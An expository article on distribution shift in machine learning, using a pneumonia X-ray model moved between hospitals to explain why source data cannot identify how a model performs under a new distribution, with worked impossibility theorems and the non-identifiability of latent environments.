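# Why training data alone cannot determine how a distribution will shift

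## What are distribution shifts, environments and identifiability?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced a model's training data and the distribution of the cases people later apply it to. For example, a diagnostic model might learn from patients in some hospitals before doctors use it in another hospital with different patients and scanners. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the usual theory of machine learning assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that this is often false in real use. Predicting how a model will perform after a shift therefore requires a further assumption about how the old distribution relates to the new one.

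### A model that moves between hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network run by Indiana University. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on Indiana's patients.

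The network's score probably fell in Indiana because it could no longer benefit from telling hospitals apart, not because it read Indiana's films badly. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, already scores 0.861 on the two hospitals combined. A network can do this because X-rays carry traces of where they were taken. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. When the team tested the pneumonia network on each training hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, no better than in Indiana.

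Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one cohort, both hospitals had the same rate. In others, one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other. Training on the unbalanced cohorts raised scores on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. The hospital's visual signature is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in some circumstances but its relation to the label changes in others. An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label in all the circumstances under consideration.

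AI models in radiology often perform worse on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covered six models and found that all six did at least somewhat worse on such data.

### Distributions, risk and ordinary training

$X$ is the input (a film) and $Y$ is the label (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of the two. Its marginals, $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$, give the frequencies of inputs and labels separately; at Mount Sinai, $P(Y=\text{pneumonia})$ was 0.342. Its conditionals give the probability of one variable when the other is known. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of pneumonia given a particular film, which a diagnostic model tries to estimate, and $P(X\mid Y)$ describes what the films of people with pneumonia look like. The support of a distribution is the set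 of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the training hospitals never X-ray children, children's films lie outside the support of the training distribution.

The source distribution, $P$, produced the training data, and the target distribution, $Q$, is the one at the hospital that uses the model.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule $f$ with the lowest average error on the pooled training examples. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the real goal as a low population risk, $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Computing this risk requires knowing the distribution $P$, so training minimises the sample average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, instead. The hypothesis class is the set of rules training chooses from. Its VC dimension is the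 size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines dividing points in a plane.

With a small VC dimension, fewer examples are needed for the sample error to be a reliable guide to the source risk $R_P(f)$, but not to the target risk. Zhao writes the target risk as $R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$, where the last term is the change in risk when the distribution changes from $P$ to $Q$. The classical theory of sample size does not bound that term.

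### Environments and mixtures

An environment is one set of circumstances with its own distribution of inputs and labels, $P_e(X,Y)$. *Causal inference using invariant prediction (2015)* treats environments as experimental conditions, each with its own sample. It allows for conditions that differ through interventions no one controlled or even knows about. Hospitals are environments of this kind. For tissue slides, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning (2026)* lists staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols among the differences between centres. Labelling can differ too. In the pneumonia data, one automatic system extracted the NIH's labels from written reports, another extracted Mount Sinai's, and human curators labelled Indiana's films, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing in all three.

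Researchers choose how finely to divide data into environments. Mount Sinai can count as one environment or two, since its inpatient wards and emergency department serve different patients.

Pooling data from several environments produces a weighted mixture:

$$P(X,Y)=\sum_e \alpha_e\,P_e(X,Y),\qquad \alpha_e\ge 0,\quad \sum_e\alpha_e=1,$$

where $\alpha_e$ is the share of the data that comes from environment $e$. Of the NIH and Mount Sinai films taken together, about 73% are the NIH's and 27% Mount Sinai's, so the pooled rate of pneumonia is 0.73 × 1.2% + 0.27 × 34.2%, or about 10%. Neither hospital has a rate anywhere near 10%.

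Errors average in the same way. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? (2020)* writes the overall training risk as $R(f)=\sum_e \alpha_e R_e(f)$, the weighted sum of the risks in the environments. A clinic that supplies 1% of the films therefore adds at most one percentage point to the pooled error rate, even if the model misclassifies all of them, so ERM puts little weight on that clinic's errors.

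*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes the target as a mixture too, with the same environments as the source but different weights. A hospital missing from training has a source weight of zero, and one that is merely rare there has a small weight, so the two cases differ only in degree. This description assumes that each $P_e$ stays fixed, so a hospital that replaces its scanner counts as a new environment.

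### Latent environments

An environment is latent when it shaped the data but the data contain no record of it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the NIH films. It examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among other conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset had no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to the test films. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain were untreated, and their lives may depend on the diagnosis.

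Nothing in the original records would have prompted anyone to compare those two groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* makes the general point that the standard audit, which splits the test data by recorded attributes such as sex or age, cannot detect differences that were never recorded in the clinical data.

Some environments are latent only because someone discarded the record of where the data came from. Machine-learning practitioners routinely merge and shuffle their data before training, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this destroys information about how the distribution differs between sources. The inputs may still carry traces of their source. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models for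 tissue images and found that all ten strongly encode the medical centre a slide came from. But such traces alone are not generally enough to split pooled data back into its environments.

### Identification and estimation

Data may fail to answer a question because the sample is too small, which is a problem of estimation, or because even an unlimited sample would not settle it, which is a problem of identification. *A general theory of identification (2020)* describes estimation as "how" to learn from data and identification as "what" anyone can learn from them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949 with a thought experiment, which Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. In it, you know the exact probability distribution of the observations, which cannot be learned from any finite sample, and ask what you still cannot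 work out.

Estimation error shrinks with more data. If ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias give seven heads, the coin could be fair or heavily loaded. After ten thousand tosses, the typical error in the estimated rate of heads is about half a percentage point, and it keeps shrinking with further tosses.

Now suppose a clerk watches the tosses, reports only 60% of them, and doesn't explain the choice. Half of the reported tosses are heads. The true rate of heads could be anywhere from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, if every hidden toss was a tail, to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, if every hidden toss was a head. A million more tosses would not narrow this range, because 400,000 of them would be hidden too. This is a problem of identification, and it follows Manski's leading example, a survey in which some outcomes are missing. The rate is partially identifiable, meaning that the data can narrow it to a range but no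 further. If we assume that the clerk hides tosses without regard to how they land, the rate is exactly 0.5, but that precision comes from the assumption, which the reported tosses could not have shown to be false.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, state the definition formally. Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, $r(s)$ the distribution of the data that this state would produce, and $\tau(s)$ the answer sought. The answer is identifiable if

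$$r(s_1)=r(s_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ \tau(s_1)=\tau(s_2)$$

for every pair of states that the assumptions allow. Assumptions do their work by striking states off the list.

When the condition fails, no method can make up for it, as the clerk's coin shows. The reports have the same distribution whether the rate is 0.3 or 0.7, so any estimate calculated from them does too. An estimator that nearly always lands close to 0.3 when the rate is 0.3 will also nearly always land close to 0.3 when the rate is 0.7. Sosa and Betancourt prove this for every kind of estimator, regardless of computing power.

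Faster machines and better algorithms help with a different problem, where a quantity is identifiable and the sample is large enough, but calculating it takes too long.

The pneumonia study has both kinds of problem. Indiana's films included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. More films from Indiana would narrow this interval. But nobody has any films from a fourth hospital, and collecting more from the first three would not be enough to determine how well the network would do there.

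### Four data situations

What is identifiable depends on the kind of data the model's builders have. The table lists four situations, adapted from a comparison of learning set-ups by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Its third column applies Koopmans's thought experiment to each situation, supposing that the builders have unlimited random samples of that kind of data.

| Situation | In the hospital example | What unlimited data would reveal | Usual name |
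|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source data | Diagnosed films from several hospitals, with no note of which came from where | P(X,Y) | Supervised learning |
| Source data with environments recorded | The same films, each marked with its hospital | Every training hospital's P_e(X,Y), and the weights α_e | Domain generalisation |
| Source data plus unlabelled target inputs | Diagnosed films from the training hospitals, and films without diagnoses from the new one | P(X,Y) and Q(X) | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
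| Some labelled target data | Films from the training hospitals, and a batch of diagnosed films from the new one | P(X,Y) and Q(X,Y) | Supervised adaptation, or transfer learning |

With labelled target data, the problem is estimation. Enough randomly chosen cases would reveal $Q$ itself, but such cases are few and expensive. In the other three situations, there are no target labels. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a model that moves from hospital P to hospital Q when unlabelled films from Q are available. They say that finding the best predictor at Q is impossible without assumptions, because the relation between films and diagnoses could differ between the hospitals in any way.

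### Assumptions about what stays the same

A claim about how environments are related, or about how the data arise, that nobody has read off the data is a structural assumption. Most of those in use name something that stays fixed while something else moves:

- Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed.
- Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed.
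- Under latent subgroup shift, unrecorded subgroups change in frequency while everything within each subgroup stays fixed.

Each of them makes a different part of the target computable. Zhao warns that the names are only diagnostic language. Calling a change "covariate shift" asserts that $P(Y\mid X)$ did not change, and that assertion needs its own support.

Structural causal models can describe where such stability might come from. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts (2021)* defines them as models in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. A shift replaces one or more of these mechanisms and leaves the rest in place. *Why did the distribution change? (2021)* gives a two-variable example, $X_1:=N_1$ and $X_2:=2X_1+N_2$, with both noise terms drawn from a standard normal distribution.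 Suppose $X_1$ is the severity of a disease and $X_2$ is the cloudiness of the film. The best prediction of severity from cloudiness is then $0.40\,X_2$. If the hospital starts to see a wider range of patients, so that the variance of $N_1$ rises from 1 to 4, disease still clouds the film exactly as before, but the best prediction of severity, which infers cause from effect, becomes $0.47\,X_2$.

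The causal diagram is a structural assumption, and so is any statement about which mechanisms can change. Recording environments does not remove the need for such assumptions. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models (2026)* finds that, without further assumptions about how environments are related, no classifier built from several training environments is guaranteed to get close to the lowest risk achievable in the target environment.

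## Why can no amount of source data settle what happens under another distribution?

Suppose that the builders of a diagnostic model have unlimited diagnosed films from the training hospitals, and unlimited films without diagnoses from the hospital that will use the model. This may still be too little to determine the right diagnoses at the new hospital. The proof is short, and it covers every method of learning at once:

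1. A learner is any procedure that turns data into a prediction rule. Its output depends only on the data it receives, apart from any random numbers it uses.
2. Two possible worlds produce data with the same distribution, so the learner's output also has the same distribution in both.
3. The correct answers in the two worlds conflict, so a rule that does well in one does badly in the other.
4. Every learner therefore does badly in at least one of the worlds.

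Steps 2 and 3 need an example, preferably one that satisfies the assumptions people actually make about shifts.

### Six odd points and six even points

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place twelve points on a line at 0, ξ, 2ξ, …, 11ξ, with ξ = 2/23 so that they all fit between 0 and 1. The source distribution gives probability 1/6 to each of the six odd multiples of ξ (ξ, 3ξ, …, 11ξ), which all have label 0. The target distribution gives probability 1/6 to each of the six even multiples (0, 2ξ, …, 10ξ), which all have label 1. Each prediction rule $h_t$ is a threshold that outputs 1 for inputs below $t$ and 0 for all others.

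No input occurs in both distributions, so no input changes its label and covariate shift holds. Each distribution is also easy to classify on its own, since a threshold at 0 labels every odd point correctly and a threshold at 1 labels every even point correctly.

A common measure of the gap between two distributions of inputs is the A-distance, which runs from 0 to 2:

$$d_{\mathcal A}(P_X,Q_X)=2\sup_{A\in\mathcal A}\,|P_X(A)-Q_X(A)|.$$

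Here $\mathcal A$ contains the sets of inputs on which two rules from the hypothesis class disagree. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them. Odd and even points alternate, so an interval can hold at most one more of one kind than of the other, and the distance is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

Yet no threshold does well on both distributions. If $t$ lies just above the $k$-th even point, the rule gets $k-1$ odd points and $6-k$ even points wrong, and its two error rates add up to 5/6. Every other threshold has a total of 1. The best joint error, $\lambda=\min_h\,[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$, is therefore 5/6. (Ben-David and colleagues print ξ for the distance and 1 − ξ for the joint error, which is right only up to constants.)

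With $n$ points of each kind, the distance is $2/n$ and the best joint error is $1-1/n$. For a thousand points of each kind, these are 0.002 and 0.999. Finer spacing brings the two input distributions arbitrarily close together, but their labels still conflict.

A richer class of rules would include one that labels all twelve points correctly, but the data would give a learner no reason to choose it. To see this, leave the target labels open. In World 1 the even points all have label 1, and in World 0 they all have label 0. The learner receives the same data either way: odd points with label 0, and even points with no label. Any rule, threshold or not, that labels an even point correctly in World 1 labels it wrongly in World 0, so

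$$R_{\text{World 1}}(h)+R_{\text{World 0}}(h)=1,$$

and at least one of the two error rates is 1/2 or more. If the learner uses random numbers, its average error rates still add up to 1. The size of the sample appears nowhere in this argument.

Letting the learner choose its own experiments does not help if it has to run them all in the source environment. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves this for an agent that repeatedly proposes a program and receives feedback on it. Suppose two worlds have the same source environment but different best programs for the target. The feedback in every round then has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the whole record of the interaction. If every other program falls short of the best one by at least Δ in each world, the agent's expected shortfall is at least Δ/2 in at least one of them.

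### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

The usual way to use unlabelled target inputs is reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples whose inputs are common in the target. This helps enormously in Ben-David and colleagues' Example 7. In one version, source inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0.9 to 1 and keep their source label, 1.

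Ordinary training of a threshold rule gives a threshold of 0.7. This rule is wrong only for source inputs above 0.9, so its source error is 0.1. But every target input is above 0.9, so its target error is 1. Reweighting concentrates training on the source examples above 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1 and brings the target error close to 0.

Example 8 changes only the target labels, which are now all 0. The learner receives the same data as before, but ordinary training now has a target error of 0, while reweighting has an error close to 1.

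As printed, Example 8 breaks covariate shift, since inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, so a defender of reweighting could fairly object that nobody recommends the method for such a case. The proof of the paper's Theorem 1 restores covariate shift by separating the supports. Above 0.9, the source now gives probability only to the odd points of a fine grid, all with label 1, and the target only to the even points. The even points could all have label 1 or all have label 0 without contradicting any source label, so covariate shift holds either way. Reweighting still copies the label of the neighbouring odd points, which is correct only if the even points have label 1. No other learner can tell which case holds either, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

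In either world of this construction, some threshold does fairly well on both distributions. If the even points have label 1, a threshold at 1 has a source error of 0.2 and a target error of 0. If they have label 0, a threshold at 0.7 has a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0. So the difficulty does not come from a poor choice of hypothesis class.

### Which assumptions are enough

The two constructions prove two theorems. By Theorem 1, covariate shift and a small best joint error do not suffice for learning the target. By Theorem 2, covariate shift and a small A-distance do not suffice either. The exact statements have the same form. For every ε > 0, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs, with the joint error (Theorem 1) or the distance (Theorem 2) at most ε, such that for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling consistent with covariate shift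 gives

$$\Pr\big[R_Q(\text{learned rule})\ge \tfrac12\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12 .$$

Theorem 2 covers every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. The labelling on which a learner fails depends on the learner. For example, a learner that always outputs 1 makes no errors in World 1, and the theorem guarantees only that it fails under some other labelling.

A small distance and a small joint error together do suffice. Ben-David and three colleagues proved this in 2006, and Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the bound. For every rule $h$ in the hypothesis class,

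$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_P(h)+D+\lambda,$$

where $D$ is half the A-distance. The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves the best joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree changes by at most $D$ between source and target. And on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up the terms gives the bound, and it means that ordinary training on source data is good enough when $D$ and $\lambda$ are both small. Covariate shift plays no part in it.

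For the twelve points with World 1's labels, the bound on the target error of the threshold at 0 is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, and the actual target error is also 1.

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate $D$, but *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) points out that measuring $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled target data. The best joint error for the twelve points is 0 in World 0 and 5/6 in World 1, even though the data are the same. So the condition that makes learning possible is itself a structural assumption.

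### When the source covers every target input

The constructions so far rely on target inputs that never occur in the source. If every target input has positive source probability and covariate shift holds, unlimited source data would reveal the label of each one. The target is then identifiable, but estimating it can still be infeasible in practice.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this under assumptions that look very generous. Covariate shift holds. Every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The learner knows that the target labels are either all 0 or all 1, so one labelled target example would settle the matter, and for this class of two rules the A-distance is zero. Even so, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ unless the number of source and target examples together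 is at least

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, $|X|$ is $2^{256}$, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the learner needs more than $10^{38}$ examples.

The square root comes from the same counting argument as in the birthday problem. Suppose half of all inputs have label 0 and half have label 1, in no recognisable pattern. The source covers all inputs evenly, and the target covers only one of the halves. To find out which half, the learner needs an input that appears in both samples, which becomes likely only when the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

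Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels helps, but not always enough. Redko and colleagues report a version of the theorem for inputs with $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, in which inputs with different labels lie at least 1/L apart. The required sample is then $\sqrt{(L+1)^d\,(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))}$. With 20 coordinates and L = 9, that is still nearly 8 billion examples. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample can then be as small as in ordinary learning.

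Unlabelled target inputs can also be necessary. Another theorem in the survey by Redko and colleagues concerns three points on a line through the origin: one on each side, with label 1, and the origin itself, with label 0. The learner must use a linear rule, which can separate the origin from either outer point but not from both. The source contains all three points, so enough source data reveal every label. The target contains the origin and only one of the outer points. Without target inputs, the learner cannot know which outer point it can safely misclassify, and the wrong choice gives a target error of 1/2.

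### Why aligning the two distributions does not help

Many neural-network methods try to work around the problem by learning an invariant representation, a set of features whose distribution is the same in source and target. The network then learns to predict source labels from those features, in the hope that its predictions will also be accurate on the target.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample on a line. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is right on both. Adding 1 to each source input and subtracting 1 from each target input aligns the two distributions exactly, with both now spread evenly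 from 0 to 1. But the source label is now 1 above 1/2, while the target label is 1 below 1/2. Any rule on the aligned inputs therefore has source and target error rates that add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

A different alignment, which replaces each target input $x$ by $2-x$, also spreads the target evenly from 0 to 1 and makes the labels agree too. Both alignments match the input distributions perfectly and allow zero source error, so only target labels, or an assumption about them, could give a reason to choose between them.

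Alignment does harm of another kind when labels differ in frequency. Suppose someone aligned the features of the NIH and Mount Sinai films perfectly. A rule based on those features would report pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. The true rates are 1.2% and 34.2%, so its two error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this type,

$$R_P+R_Q\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{JS}(P_Z,Q_Z)\big)^2,$$

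which applies when the label frequencies $P_Y$ and $Q_Y$ are at least as far apart as the feature distributions $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$. The Jensen–Shannon distance, $d_{JS}$, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound is loose. For the two hospitals it gives only about 8 percentage points, and for the example on the line it gives zero.

The team also trained a network to align features between three datasets of digits, two handwritten and one photographed. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, since digit frequencies differ between the datasets, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

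### Estimating the damage is no easier

Predicting how badly a given model will do on the target distribution is, in general, no easier than finding a good model for it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes perfect knowledge of the source distribution $P(X,Y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $Q(X)$. Even then, its Proposition 1 shows that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift single out one target conditional, $Q(Y\mid X)$.

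Anyone who knows $Q(X)$ and $Q(Y\mid X)$ can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. Conversely, if the data leave two conditionals possible, they cannot determine the accuracy of every classifier. For example, a classifier could output 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under the first conditional than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less probable. Its error is strictly higher under the first conditional, although the data are the same.

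The proposition rules out an estimator that works for an arbitrary classifier under every kind of shift. The accuracy of a particular classifier may still be known when the labels are not. For example, a rule that outputs 1 for three of the even points and 0 for the other three has an error of exactly 1/2 in both World 1 and World 0. The kind of shift also matters, because the same data can imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. Garg and colleagues propose an estimator that does well on many benchmarks, but they say it must fail for some shifts.

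A model could allow for uncertainty by predicting a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the two-worlds argument to such sets. If the sets must include the true label often enough for every class, they need extra labels to be reliable in one world, and those labels are unnecessary in the other. Sets that are both reliable and small again require a restriction on $Q(Y\mid X)$.

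### Are the two worlds contrived?

The grid refutes the general claim that covariate shift and similar inputs are enough, even though it is an unrealistic example, because a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic. Nobody expects labels to alternate between neighbouring points on a grid, and most people would guess World 0, where all twelve points have the same label.

Less strange pairs of worlds are easy to find wherever the target includes inputs that the source lacks. If the training hospitals never X-ray children, a shadow that indicates pneumonia in an adult might also indicate pneumonia in a child, or it might be normal anatomy at that age. A paediatrician would know which, but the adult films are the same in both cases. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves the corresponding result for engineers who test dynamic systems for instability. The engineers have records of how the system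 behaves under baseline conditions, but for deployment they know only the conditions. Once conditions with no recorded behaviour are probable enough in deployment, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the stable world detects instability at most 5% of the time in the unstable one.

A more serious version of the objection is that the theorems consider only the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They assume that nature draws the whole problem (source inputs, target inputs and a common labelling rule) from a known probability distribution. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label in the light of the data, and with unlimited samples its expected error is

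$$1-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[\max_y\,\Pr(y\mid x,\ \text{data})\Big].$$

In the twelve-point example, suppose World 1 has a prior probability of 1%. The best learner then outputs 0 and is wrong 1% of the time on average. If the prior is 50%, the best learner is wrong half the time. Calling World 1 contrived amounts to claiming that 1% is closer to the truth than 50%. That may well be right, but the data cannot have shown it. Both worlds produce the data with equal probability, so by Bayes's rule the odds between them stay the same.

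The remaining option is to decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from the hardness results that any guarantee under arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or permission to abstain. A learner that abstains on all the even points makes no mistakes in either world, but it is useless on those points. Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs gives no protection when the labels of familiar inputs change, as in the printed version of Example 8. Deciding when to abstain can also take too much computation. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that rejecting single inputs and rejecting a whole target distribution are equally hard computationally, and that even for linear rules, neither can be done efficiently in general without assumptions about the training distribution.

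### No-free-lunch theorems and Hume's problem

The two-worlds argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of 1990s results that people often summarise as "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a basic version by counting. Suppose a function gives one of $k$ labels to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has the labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and for each possible label at an unseen input, exactly $1/k$ of these functions give that label.

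In one example, inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with arithmetic modulo 19, fit these data, but the first gives $f(0)=0$ and the second gives $f(0)=9$. Most people would guess the first, but any preference for the simpler formula must come from something other than these three observations.

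The conclusion that all learners do equally well on average depends on giving every function the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that nothing supports this weighting and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their objection does not apply to the two-worlds argument, which uses no weights. That argument shows only that every learner fails in some world, so some learners may still be far better than others in the worlds people actually meet.

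More data also affects the two results differently. In the counting argument, each new labelled input leaves fewer unseen, and if the set of inputs is finite, enough data will cover all of it. Under a shift, inputs outside the source's support stay unseen no matter how many samples are drawn from the source.

Experience with earlier shifts does not by itself settle what happens under a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a sequence of learning problems and find that the problems already solved place no restriction on the next one. In their view, learning works in practice because some functions are more likely than others in the real world. Functions that simple mechanisms can compute occur more often.

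The underlying problem goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that logic alone cannot justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that defending such inferences by their past success is circular. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the assumption machine learning needs here is close to what Hume called the uniformity of nature. Hume's doubt applies to the source as well, since logic does not guarantee that tomorrow's patients at Mount Sinai will resemble today's. Statistical learning theory sets that doubt aside by assuming that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. According to the two-worlds argument, even if this assumption holds within the source and within the target, source data cannot determine what happens in the target.

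Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for one general principle that would justify all induction. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model chosen for the problem, and that we can reasonably expect an algorithm to do as well as the chosen model allows. The model then needs its own justification in each application. For a classifier that moves between hospitals, that justification has to come from what people know about the scanners, the patients and how doctors make the diagnosis.

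## Can pooled data reveal the environments they came from?

Data pooled from several environments could show how distributions shift if we knew which environment each example came from. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable records of this. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the environments from the pooled examples.

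A mixture can be split in endlessly many ways. The NIH and Mount Sinai films together have a pneumonia rate of about 10%. Two equally large hospitals with rates of 5% and 15% would give the same pooled rate, and so would a single hospital with a rate of 10%. Knowing the whole joint distribution does not help. Take any function $w(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1, and send each example to a first pile with probability $w(x,y)$ and to a second pile otherwise. If $\alpha$ is the share that goes to the first pile, the two piles have the distributions

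$$P_1=\frac{w\,P}{\alpha},\qquad P_2=\frac{(1-w)\,P}{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha P_1+(1-\alpha)P_2=P.$$

For any $w$ that leaves neither pile empty, the piles mix back to exactly the observed distribution. One choice of $w$ separates bright films from dark ones, and another puts all the pneumonia cases in one pile. The choice matters because different splits make different features look invariant.

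### One table, two worlds

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the pooled data $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees with it 85% of the time. Given the label, the two features err independently. The data come from two equally large environments that nobody recorded, and there are two accounts of what those environments were:

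- In World A, $X_1$ is invariant and agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. $X_2$ is spurious, with an agreement rate of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second.
- In World B, $X_2$ is invariant and agrees with the label 85% of the time everywhere. $X_1$ is spurious, with an agreement rate of 80% in the first environment and 70% in the second.

Multiplying the rates gives the probability of each pattern of agreement:

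| Features that agree with the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The two pooled columns are identical. The first entry is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 in both worlds, and the others follow in the same way. If the data recorded each example's environment, anyone could compare the environments and see which feature's agreement rate had changed.

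Suppose that in the target the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Copying $X_1$ is then right 75% of the time in World A and 10% in World B, while copying $X_2$ is right 10% of the time in World A and 85% in World B. The pooled data are the same in both worlds, so they give no reason to prefer either rule.

The same pooled table could also come from four equally large environments, one for each combination of a 70% or 80% rate for $X_1$ with an 80% or 90% rate for $X_2$. Neither feature would then be invariant.

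Theorem 1 of *ZIN* generalises the example. Lin and colleagues define the invariant features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label, and call the remaining features $X_s$ spurious. Under a mild technical condition, they show that for any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ there is another division of the features, into $X_v'$ and $X_s'$, such that

- $X_v'$ differs from $X_v$ and includes at least one of the spurious features, and
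- a causal model with $X_v'$ as the invariant features generates exactly the same $P(X,Y)$.

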